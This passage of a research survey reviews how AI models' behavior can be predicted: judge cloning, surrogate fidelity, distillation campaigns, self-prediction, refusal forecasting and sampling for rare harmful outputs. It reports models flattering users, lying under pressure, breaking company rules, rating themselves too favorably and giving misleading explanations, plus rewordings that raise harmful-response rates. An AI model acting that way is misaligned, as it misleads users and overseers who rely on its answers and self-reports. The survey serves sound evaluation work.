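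Some agreement rates in the study were high, with small students matching a 14-billion-parameter teacher on 89.1% of problems in AddSub and 94.5% in MultiArith, two sets of simple arithmetic word problems. Ramesh and colleagues take this as a sign that well-defined rules transfer effectively. However, each problem has one correct answer, so two models that can do arithmetic will agree on most problems even if neither was trained on the other's answers. The control with an independent teacher would show how much of the 94.5% agreement came from distillation.

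### Cloning a judge

On tasks without an official correct answer, a clone has fewer chances to match the target just by being right. One such task is judging, in which a language model grades other models' replies. In *JudgeStealer* (2026), Sun, Lin and colleagues trained small models to copy the judgments of four large ones. The large models scored each reply from 1 to 10. The small models trained on these scores, and on comparisons and rankings that the researchers derived from them.

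The results below are for copies with 1.7 billion parameters, tested on a collection of prompts called GPT4All.

| Target model | Same score | Score within one point | Same choice between two replies | Same ranking of several replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 36.1% | 61.0% | 78.3% | 63.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.0% | 67.0% | 81.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.3% | 64.0% | 85.8% | 71.0% |
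| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.0% | 73.3% | 87.0% | 71.7% |

The best accuracy for scoring reported in the abstract is 73.3%, with a predicted score counted as correct if it is within one point of the target's. The same copy matches the target's score exactly 54.0% of the time. The looser rule also makes guessing easier. If a judge gave 60% of replies a 7, 8 or 9, a predictor that always said 8 would be within one point 60% of the time, close to the 61.0% for the copy of GPT-5.4. Without the distribution of the targets' scores, nobody can tell how much of that 61.0% reflects learning.

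Choices between two replies are easier to interpret, because a coin flip would match about half of them. Sun and colleagues also turned the targets' own scores into comparisons, which matched the targets' direct choices 88.7% of the time on average, so a perfect copy of the scores would reach a rough ceiling of 89%. The copy of GPT-5.4 covered nearly three quarters of the distance from 50% to that ceiling. The copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro came close to this average ceiling, although the ceiling for that model may be higher. Two competent judges would agree on many pairs without any cloning, so these figures too would be more informative next to the independent-teacher control.

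Sun and colleagues tried copies with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and found that larger ones generally matched the targets better, although the match on choices between two replies improved little beyond 4 billion. But Ramesh and colleagues found that agreement with the teacher fell as students grew. The two results may be compatible, because a larger student that can already solve a math problem makes its own kind of mistakes on it, but has to learn a grading habit from the target.

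Copies also did better when GPT-5.4 wrote out its reasoning before scoring and the copies trained on that reasoning as well as the scores. They agreed with GPT-5.4 on which of two replies to prefer 88.6% of the time, up from 78.3%, but exact agreement on scores rose only from 36.1% to 38.5%. Writing out its reasoning may also have made GPT-5.4 a more consistent judge and therefore easier to copy.

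### Whether a stand-in uses the same evidence

A copy can give the same answer as the target for different reasons, and it will then predict the wrong answer when someone changes the part of the prompt that mattered to the target. *Surrogate Fidelity* measures this problem across eleven models in four families: four Llama models, four Qwen models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Chlenski and colleagues didn't train any of these models to imitate another, so their results describe off-the-shelf stand-ins, and a trained clone could do better.

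They compared the models at three levels. *Prediction fidelity* concerns the answer and how strongly the model favors it. For a yes-or-no question, they took the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". They then calculated r², the share of the variation in one model's log-odds that a linear fit to the other's explains. An r² of 1 means a perfect linear relation and 0 means none, but r² does not measure how often the models' answers match.

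Two models have high *attribution fidelity* if the same sentences in the prompt contribute similar amounts to both models' answers. The researchers measured each sentence's contribution by deleting only that sentence and recording how much the log-odds of the answer changed. For example, if a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, its log-odds are 1.39. If deleting a sentence lowers the probability to 0.6, the log-odds fall to 0.41, so the sentence contributed 0.98.

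*Mechanistic fidelity* compares what happens inside the two models when a sentence is removed. It requires the weights of both, so the researchers could measure it only between open models.

On BoolQ, with 3,270 prompts and 27,516 sentence deletions, the median r² between pairs of models was 0.718 for prediction fidelity and 0.451 for attribution fidelity. When the researchers deleted single words instead, prediction fidelity was 0.719 and attribution fidelity only 0.168. Prediction fidelity was nearly always higher on other tests of reading and reasoning too, and it exceeded attribution fidelity in 360 of 385 comparisons between two models. Random variation between runs can't explain the low attribution fidelity for sentence deletions, because repeated measurements of the same attributions gave an r² of at least 0.913.

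The models therefore agreed more on the answer than on what drove it, but part of the gap comes from how r² works. Most of the models could distinguish "yes" questions from "no" questions, so their log-odds formed two clusters, one for each correct answer. Two models whose clusters line up have a high r² even if they share no finer pattern of confidence. The effect of a deletion is a change within a single prompt, so the distance between the clusters cancels out.

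Chlenski and colleagues checked this by analyzing the two kinds of question separately.

| BoolQ questions included | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer "yes" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "no" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Correct answer "yes", both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Correct answer "no", both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

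Within one kind of question, the gap shrinks or disappears, and it reverses when both models are right. Keeping only those questions also narrows the range of log-odds, which by itself lowers r². As with the earlier problem of accuracy and agreement, much of the apparent similarity between two models comes from both answering correctly. In its abstract for the ICML machine learning conference, *Surrogate Fidelity* describes agreement on predictions as "necessary but insufficient" for applying explanations of an open model to a closed one. The separate analysis supports the claim that agreement is insufficient, but it also makes the size of the overall gap harder to interpret.

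The internal comparisons were also misleading. Attention, a measure of which parts of the prompt a network draws on, was very similar between open models (median r² of 0.904), but a model's attention explained almost none of the variation in attributions (0.002). Deleting a sentence also disturbed the networks' internal states by similar amounts (0.843), but how far the disturbance pointed toward "yes" or "no" was much less similar (0.201). Looking inside an open stand-in would have given false confidence, while the deletion test, which needs only the answer probabilities, would have revealed the difference.

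A stand-in is still useful on some prompts. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 14B to predict which sentence of a passage influenced GPT-4o the most. On the one-third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported the answer, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple count of shared words and 29% for chance. On the other prompts it was right 47% of the time. Choosing the prompts on which Qwen was most confident did not improve the result, so a forecaster can't use the stand-in's confidence to decide when to trust it.

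The owner of a trained clone should test it on edited prompts as well as new ones. If the owner wants to know how the target would respond to a contract without its third clause, the test set should include contracts with clauses removed and the target's actual responses to them.

### When the provider updates the target

When the target model is updated, its clone still predicts the old version's behavior, and nothing in the clone's output shows that it is out of date.

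How well a clone of the old version predicts the new one depends on how much the target's choices changed and whether the changes fall on questions the clone already got wrong. Suppose the clone agrees with the old version on 90% of two-option questions, and the old and new versions agree on 85%. If the clone's errors and the target's changes fall on different questions, the clone agrees with the new version on 75%. If they overlap as much as possible, it agrees on 95%. If they are independent, it agrees on 78% (0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15).

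None of the studies described here followed a clone through an update, but two measured how much related models differ. Krishna and colleagues trained five models on the same data to answer questions about a passage, changing only the random numbers used at the start. All five were about equally accurate. On ordinary test questions, the average overlap between two models' answers was 90.4 on a scale where 100 means identical. On mostly nonsensical questions built from Wikipedia text, it fell to 53.0. Even if a provider only retrained its model in the same way, some of the model's answers would change, and many more would change on unusual inputs.

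Real updates change more than the starting numbers. *Surrogate Fidelity* reports a prediction fidelity on BoolQ of 0.838 between GPT-4o and its successor, GPT-4.1, and 0.852 between GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. By this measure, Meta's model was as good a stand-in for GPT-4o as OpenAI's own later model. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B were much closer, at 0.956, so some updates would make a clone only slightly less accurate.

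An owner can check for staleness by sending the same test prompts to the target after each update. With 400 prompts and a true agreement of 85%, the standard error is about 1.8 points, which is small enough to detect a large drop. At the 8.8 cents per question calculated earlier for Claude Fable 5.2, the check costs about $35. The owner also needs to know how often the old version gave the same answer on repeated runs, since otherwise sampling noise looks like a change in behavior.

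### Limits that providers place on distillation

Cloning a closed model also depends on the provider's permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of violating its terms of service and regional restrictions by generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method and notes that frontier laboratories routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. It objects to competitors using the method to acquire Claude's abilities.

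Later accusations involved even more data. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* reported that Anthropic had said in a letter to two US senators that Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts and 28.8 million exchanges between April and June 2026. The Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞 reported in *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026) that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to detect and counter distillation campaigns. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) and described the campaigns as breaches of the providers' terms of use.

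These figures show how much other developers value the outputs of frontier models, but they are weak evidence that a clone predicts the original's choices. They count exchanges, accounts and tokens, not how often a resulting model agrees with Claude. The campaigns' sixteen million exchanges are also 1,600 times the 10,000 labels used for a narrow surrogate in the earlier cost example.

Providers' defenses against distillation can affect even someone who wants only a predictor. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods cut the data distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the safeguards restrict access to Claude's reasoning and that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. In the judging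 study, written reasoning was the kind of data associated with the closest match to GPT-5.4's choices, so an outsider who can't get it may end up with a less faithful clone.

The provider faces none of these restrictions. It can train on the target's full probabilities and reasoning, and make a new clone before releasing each update. Outsiders can get much the same access to an open-weight target, which doesn't change as long as they keep the file.

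## The view that a model is its own best predictor

Some researchers think that a model has access to its own dispositions that an outside model lacks, however much behavioral data the outside model gets. That data covers only prompts that someone has sent, so the outside model has to extrapolate to other prompts. The target model's weights determine its response to every prompt, and it can use those same weights to forecast its choices.

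*Self-prediction* is a model's forecast of its own behavior, and *cross-prediction* is a forecast by a different model. (Forecasters that start as a copy of the target's weights, like Levy and colleagues', and agents that guess their own next tool call rely on the same idea.)

Self-prediction still requires running the target model, so it saves money only if the forecast is shorter than the answer. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, a 1,000-token question with a ten-token forecast would cost 0.84 cents, compared with 8.8 cents for the full answer in the earlier example. But Fable 5.2 might use as many reasoning tokens for the forecast as it would have used for the answer.

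### Training models to forecast their own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran the founding experiment in *Looking Inward*. They put a prompt inside a hypothetical question and asked a model to predict one property of its answer. For example, they asked what the second character of its output would be if it had to complete "Early in 1931, the". They also asked whether the next number it wrote in a sequence would be even, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. If they had asked for the whole answer, a model could have ignored the hypothetical wording and simply answered the prompt. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then checked each prediction against the model's actual answer to the prompt alone, at temperature zero.

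Without training, the models did about as well as the majority baseline. GPT-4o, for example, was right 32.6% of the time. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior and tested it on the same properties in tasks that were not in the training data. A model might train on the second character of its Wikipedia completions, then be tested on the second character of the next animal in a list. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 49.4%.

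To test whether another model could predict the target's behavior as well as the target could, researchers trained one on the same number and mix of examples of that behavior.

| Target | Accuracy predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o was the more capable model, but it predicted Llama's behavior less accurately than Llama did, so general ability can't explain the results in both directions. More data did not close the gap either. In a separate test, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama plateaued at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. The advantage of self-prediction shrank to 0.8 points for GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model.

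Self-prediction did better in this comparison but was still wrong about half the time. If GPT-4o's untrained score was close to its majority baseline, training closed only a quarter of the gap between that baseline and 100% accuracy. Sampling noise explains little of the remaining error, because the targets ran at temperature zero.

The self-trained models could also forecast how often they would give each answer. Suppose a model that has to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second character of its answer is then "a" 70% of the time, and a perfectly calibrated forecast would give "a" that probability. In a test of this kind with Llama, self-prediction training reduced the average gap between forecast and actual probabilities from 23.0 points to 8.7. Cross-prediction training reduced it only to 21.3. The training examples showed only the most likely answer,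 without its probability, so the model can't have copied the probabilities from them. Llama improved less on other properties.

Binder and colleagues also tested whether a model's self-predictions change when its behavior does. They took the GPT-4o they had trained to predict itself and changed its behavior by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its answer had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7%, an adjustment that a clone of the old version could not have made.

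Binder and colleagues hypothesize that a model might predict its own behavior by simulating itself. Before writing the first token of the forecast, it would compute the answer it would give and then a property of that answer. This would explain why self-prediction failed on long outputs. Models couldn't beat the majority baseline when they forecast the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a response. One pass through the network is probably not enough to simulate a whole review. Long outputs are also where a short forecast would save the most money.

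The advantage also disappeared on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Llama and GPT-4o each predicted whether Llama would switch its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time, well above the 50% baseline, but GPT-4o was right 76.5% of the time. Llama's reaction may be regular enough for another model to learn from examples.

### Self-knowledge or similarity

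*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a reply by Song, Hu and Mahowald, who argued that a model predicts another model better the more similar the two are in behavior or architecture. A model is most similar to itself, so it should be its own best predictor even without special access. Song and colleagues found that models had no advantage in predicting themselves beyond what similarity would produce. Binder and colleagues' comparison of Llama and GPT-4o can't rule out this explanation because the two models come from different companies.

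If similarity explains a model's advantage in predicting itself, a forecaster could use a cheap model that behaves much like the target and get predictions almost as good as the target's own. The two models need not come from the same company, as Chlenski and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4o with Llama 3.3 70B showed.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, proposed a stricter definition, under which a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states through a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. This is close to what someone choosing a predictor would want to know. They applied the definition to temperature because Comşa and Shanahan had earlier counted a model's correct report of its own temperature as introspection.

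Researchers asked four models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to write a factual, neutral or crazy sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). Each model then judged whether its own temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, regardless of the actual setting. Other models that were given the same sentences and instructions were just as accurate, and neither group beat chance.

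This shows that a fluent self-report can come from general knowledge of language models, but it is weaker evidence about a model's reports of its own choices. The software applies the temperature after the network has computed its probabilities, so the network never receives the setting as an input. But a model's preference for one answer over another comes from its weights.

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, takes a middle position. Lindsey accepts that models predict themselves better than other models can, because they have privileged access to their own learned abstractions. But Lindsey argues that the experiments don't show that a model is aware of its own processing, and so would call the ability self-modeling and reserve "introspection" for access to internal states. Lindsey tested for that access separately, by adding the activity pattern of a concept to a model's internal activity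 and asking whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at the best settings. The experiment did not involve forecasting choices, so this figure doesn't measure how accurately a model can do that.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a later test, found no advantage for self-prediction over cross-prediction. The researchers searched responses to real users' prompts for odd behavior, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They turned thousands of such experiments into questions about whether a particular edit would change a particular behavior. The answer was "yes" if the edit moved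 the behavior's rate by at least 50 percentage points and "no" if it moved the rate by at most 15.

They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 23,944 of these questions about Qwen, and trained separate copies of both on the same number about Llama. For each target, the other model did as well as the target itself. All four trained models matched or came close to Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on the target and only read the conversation.

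Karvonen and colleagues mention that Li and colleagues did find an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models. Li and colleagues studied a narrower question, whether removing a planted hint would change the model's answer. The effect may be fragile. Or both models may first have to learn the target's general tendencies, which takes more data when the questions are varied, and the target's advantage may appear only afterward.

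### Forecasting how often a model does something

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether models can predict their own general tendencies, such as how often they give in to pressure. Its nine evaluations covered behavior such as sycophancy, lying under pressure and breaking a company's rules. The 12 models tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, each with and without reasoning.

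Each evaluation is divided into conditions, and each condition has a measured rate. In the sycophancy test, a condition is an academic subject, and its rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The score is the correlation between forecast and measured rates across conditions. A forecaster can therefore score well even if its forecasts are all too high or too low, as long as they are higher where the behavior is more common.

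| Information for the forecast | Target about itself | Target about AI agents in general | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 (their answers about themselves) |
| The target's measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 | not given | 0.28 (Claude Sonnet 4 about the target) |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 (their answers about themselves) |

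The target model's predictions about itself were the worst forecast in every row. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would give in 0% of the time in every subject. Averaging the other models' measured rates, without asking any model for a prediction, gave a much better forecast, with a correlation of 0.53.

When the models saw the exact questions, their answers about themselves correlated 0.27 with their own behavior and 0.25 with the behavior of other models. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models mostly describe AI assistants in general. The models also describe themselves too favorably. For behaviors where a high rate is harmful, models that saw only a description gave themselves rates 15 points lower than they gave a generic agent. Frontier models' self-reports were not significantly more accurate than smaller models'.

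Self-knowledge could have helped considerably on some tests. In the evaluations of whether agents follow a company's policy, up to about 97% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model. Self-prediction from the exact questions also added a little information beyond the other models' behavior, with a correlation of 0.12 after accounting for that behavior. This correlation may partly reflect general skill at reading the questions rather than self-knowledge.

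Binder and colleagues got their better results from trained models and single, short answers. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that training can teach a model to report a property of its answer to one prompt because the model computes that answer in a single pass, but no single pass computes a rate over hundreds of prompts. When they fine-tuned four models on the models' own measured behavior, self-prediction improved for the behavior in the training data but did not transfer broadly. The training also changed that behavior, so the forecasts partly described the models as they had been before training. Someone who can't measure a rate directly would do better to measure it in similar models than to ask the target model to predict it.

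### Whether a model's explanations help others predict it

A model might provide useful information about its own behavior even if another model makes the forecast. In a test of *counterfactual simulatability*, the target model answers a question and explains its answer, and a different model uses the explanation to predict the target's answer to a related question. This method requires one run of the target and could avoid many others.

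In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 18 target models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They turned entries from seven datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. For each of 7,000 questions, they picked a counterfactual, another entry from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. Five smaller or mid-sized models then predicted the target's answer to the counterfactual. Each predictor was given the original question and the target's answer, and predicted once with the target's explanation and once without it.

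Let A₀ be the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it. Mayne and colleagues define the normalized simulatability gain as

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

which is the share of the predictors' errors that the explanation removes, on balance. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 10 points out of a possible 30, so the NSG is 33%.

Explanations raised accuracy for all 18 targets, by between 3.8 and 10.8 points, and NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. These ranges imply that accuracy for the target with the largest gain in points was at most about 70% without explanations and 81% with them. Average NSG varied by subject, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes.

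Random variation in the targets' answers limited the possible scores, but most results were far below that limit. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always knew the target's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8%, but the actual NSG was 35.6%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation might help, regardless of which model wrote it. They replaced the target's explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer, using the top three models in each family.

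| Target family | NSG with the target's own explanation | NSG with an outsider's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The target's own explanation was better than an outsider's in every family, even when the outsider was a stronger model. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. But the advantage is small, since outsiders' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. If predictors are wrong 30% of the time without an explanation, the target's extra knowledge adds about 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points of accuracy.

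Some explanations were badly misleading. After reading the explanation, all five predictors were wrong in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 15.1% for the tiny Qwen3-0.6B, with the other frontier models nearer the low end. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, explaining that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. With the genders swapped, it swerved, so a predictor that relied on the stated principle would have confidently made the wrong prediction.

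The benefit of explanations also depends on who reads them. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked two language models to predict other models' answers to variations of yes-or-no trivia questions. Explanations raised the weaker predictor's accuracy by about 30 points on average and the stronger one's by about 15, partly because the stronger one had less room to improve. Without explanations, the stronger predictor was right 62.7% of the time on questions with extra context, and the weaker one 40.5%. A score below 50% on yes-or-no questions suggests that the weaker predictor often declined to guess, so some of its gain may have come from guessing more often. Human participants also predicted better with explanations.

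In a later experiment, reported in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had GPT-5 mini predict how three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters would answer questions about Wikipedia passages. They counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the target model's answer exactly, apart from minor formatting. Explanations that the target gave after answering raised accuracy by only 2.8 to 4.5 points. Naming the sentence of the passage that most influenced the target, which the researchers found by altering the passage, added 9.9 to 16.9 points.

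Giving GPT-5 mini the step-by-step reasoning that Llama wrote before answering raised its prediction accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models. Most of the benefit was therefore not specific to Llama. The reasoning evidently helped GPT-5 mini understand the passage, which helps it predict any model that reads the same passage competently.

Karvonen and colleagues collected examples of odd model behavior and gave the target model's ordinary explanations to five predictors, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. None predicted the behavior better than it had from the conversation alone. The researchers then used the results of the prompt-editing experiments to train the targets to explain their behavior. The new explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse, because they confidently named specific causes that were often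 wrong.

Karvonen and colleagues think their results may differ from Mayne and colleagues' because the two studies used different types of task. A patient profile has a few labeled features, and a target's account of which ones most affected its answer can be useful. In a long conversation, the target's behavior may depend on a detail such as the names of two parameters, which its account is unlikely to include.

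### Whether models foresee their own refusals

Refusals seem well suited to self-prediction because developers train them deliberately. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* tested four models on 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, each in three wordings. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse a request and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It then received the same request in a new conversation that did not include the prediction.

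The table gives the share of correct predictions, grouped by how often the model actually refused the request.

| Actual refusal rate | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 93.8% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 68.7% |
| 20–40% | 75.0% | 77.8% | 66.0% | 55.6% |
| 60–80% | 75.0% | 78.8% | 69.1% | 66.7% |
| 80–100% | 100% | 96.5% | 95.8% | 98.9% |
| All requests | 93.0% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 80.0% |

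Most requests in the two middle groups drew refusals for one or two of their three wordings. Always guessing the more common outcome for such a request would be right about 67% of the time. The Claude models beat that by 8 to 12 percentage points, GPT-5.2 roughly matched it, and Llama matched it in one group and fell short in the other.

The study also sorted requests into five levels of harm before testing. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly predicted its own behavior on 91.0% of requests at Level 3, the borderline level, and on 79.3% at Level 4, "likely harmful". Models refused 0.3% of requests at Level 3 and 57% at Level 4. If those rates hold for Sonnet 4, always guessing "complies" at Level 3 would have been right 99.7% of the time, more often than self-prediction. Always guessing "refuses" at Level 4 would have been right only 57% of the time, so self-prediction was clearly better there.

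The paper has no majority baseline or outside predictor, but these rates allow a rough comparison. If the model complied with every request at Levels 1 and 2 and refused every request at Level 5, the most harmful, always guessing "complies" would be right about 74% of the time. Under the same assumption, guessing "refuses" at Levels 4 and 5 and "complies" otherwise would be right about 93% of the time, the same as Sonnet 4's own predictions. A rule that uses only the request's harm level could therefore have done as well, so Sonnet 4's high accuracy is not evidence of privileged access.

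Llama's low score came mainly from predicting refusal too often. The study separates this kind of bias from the ability to tell the two kinds of request apart, which it measures as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate).

The hit rate is the share of actual refusals that the model predicted, and the false alarm rate is the share of compliant responses for which it wrongly predicted refusal. The function z converts a proportion to its position on a standard normal curve. Llama had a d′ of 3.29, slightly above Sonnet 4.5's 3.25, though its accuracy was almost 16 points lower. A forecaster who knew about the bias could partly correct for it by requiring stronger evidence before predicting a refusal.

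Stated confidence was a useful guide to accuracy for only some of the models. Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest confidence rating to 85.4% of its predictions, and 98.3% of those were correct. Only 76.3% of Llama's most confident predictions were correct, and GPT-5.2 gave the highest rating to 80% of its wrong predictions.

For all of these accuracies, the study counted a partial refusal, such as declining the request but offering a safer alternative, as a refusal. When it counted only full refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 56.8%, while Llama's barely changed, at 79.7%. This is because GPT-5.2 often refuses only in part, whereas Llama tends to refuse or comply outright.

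## The view that the real model must be run, with a cheap model choosing the inputs

Clones, utility models and self-forecasts all work best for behavior that a target shows often, but a developer deciding whether to release a model usually worries about very rare behavior, such as giving usable instructions for a weapon. Some researchers think that such behavior should not be forecast from a surrogate's answers. They run the target on a sample of inputs and use a cheap model only to help choose the sample.

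Suppose a target gives dangerous instructions on 1 in 10,000 prompts. A surrogate that always predicts a safe answer has 99.99% fidelity but misses every dangerous one. More labels help little, because 10,000 labeled prompts contain about one dangerous answer to learn from. A surrogate that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers gives an estimate of the rate of dangerous answers that is about 100 times too high. Refusal classifiers, for example, are wrong far more than 1% of the time.

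Rare behavior is also easy to miss when each prompt is run only once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open models. At temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each request at normal temperature, it gave at least one harmful response to 74.0% of them. They also had another model reword the requests. The worst of 25 rewordings of a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised the probability of a harmful response from Microsoft's Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. A predictor based on similarity of meaning, like Ho's stored questions, would give nearly the same forecast for both wordings.

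The alternative is to run the target model and measure how often it misbehaves. If it misbehaves on 30 of 10,000 randomly chosen prompts, its rate is about 0.3%, with a standard error of about 0.05 percentage points. This estimate doesn't show which future prompts will cause trouble, but it doesn't rely on a surrogate's predictions. However, nearly all of the runs turn up nothing of interest. A cheap model can reduce this waste by choosing prompts that are more likely to cause misbehavior.

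### Sampling unevenly and correcting for it

Suppose a cheap model marks 100 prompts out of 1,000 as suspicious. A researcher runs the target on 50 of these and on 50 of the other 900, and it misbehaves on 20 of the first group and 1 of the second. Counting all 100 runs equally would give a rate of 21%, which is much too high because suspicious prompts make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the pool. Weighting each group by its real size gives

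(100 × 20/50 + 900 × 1/50) / 1,000 = (40 + 18) / 1,000 = 5.8%.

Every outcome in this estimate came from running the target model. If the cheap model had marked prompts at random, the estimate would still be right on average but less precise.

*Active testing* applies the same idea with a separate probability for each item. It was originally meant to reduce the number of correct answers needed, which human experts often have to supply, rather than the number of runs of the target. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced its computation enough to make it practical for language models. They wanted to estimate a target's average loss over a pool of N questions using the correct answers to only M of them. The loss on a question is −log of the probability that the target gave to the correct answer.

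They began by showing a small model a few labeled examples in its prompt, and did not update it afterward. This surrogate then assigned probabilities to the possible answers for every question in the pool. From these and the target's own probabilities, the researchers calculated the loss they should expect on each question, which is high where the two models disagree. They drew a question at random, with a chance proportional to its expected loss, looked up the correct answer and recorded the target's actual loss. After M draws, they multiplied each loss by a weight and took the average. The weight for draw number m is

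v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1),

where q is the probability that the draw would pick that question.

With 1,000 questions and a budget of 100, a uniform first draw gives each question a probability of q = 0.001 and a weight of 1. A question five times as likely to be drawn has a weight of 0.28, and one a fifth as likely has a weight of 4.60. Questions that the surrogate makes more likely to be drawn therefore count for less, which cancels the effect of drawing them more often.

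Berrada and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of text classification, with Llama 2 models of 7 and 70 billion parameters as targets. Active testing cut the squared error of the estimates by 32% in the median case compared with random sampling, and typically by 25% to 50%. The squared error of a random sample is inversely proportional to its size, so random sampling would need about 47% more labels to match a 32% cut. The 7-billion-parameter surrogate and Google's Gemma 3 4B both worked well for the 70-billion-parameter target.

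This version still runs the target on the whole pool to find disagreements, so it doesn't help when running the target is the main expense. Berrada and colleagues also chose questions by the surrogate's uncertainty alone, which requires only M runs of the target, and still got good samples. In another version, they already had all the correct answers and used them to pick questions on which the surrogate did badly. This beat random selection on three of the four datasets and roughly matched it on the fourth.

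The method failed on SST-2, a set of film reviews, when the 70-billion-parameter model was both surrogate and target and had examples in its prompt. Berrada and colleagues traced the failure to wrong labels. The target gave the recorded label a probability below about 5% on 136 reviews, and 67% of those labels were wrong. Removing all 136 reviews solved the problem. The wrong labels probably did damage because of how the method weights reviews. When surrogate and target both give the right answer with high confidence, the expected loss is tiny, so the method rarely draws the review. If it does draw one with a wrong label, a huge loss gets a huge weight. The smaller surrogate, whose predictions were less confident, worked well in the same setting.

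The same weakness appears when models write out their answers. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that two adapted versions of the weighted method did no better than random sampling, because large weights magnify every mismatch between surrogate and target. They instead sampled from groups of questions, as in the example with suspicious prompts. Their surrogate answered each question ten times, and they sorted the questions into five groups by how much the meaning of its answers varied. They then sampled a larger share of the groups with more varied answers.

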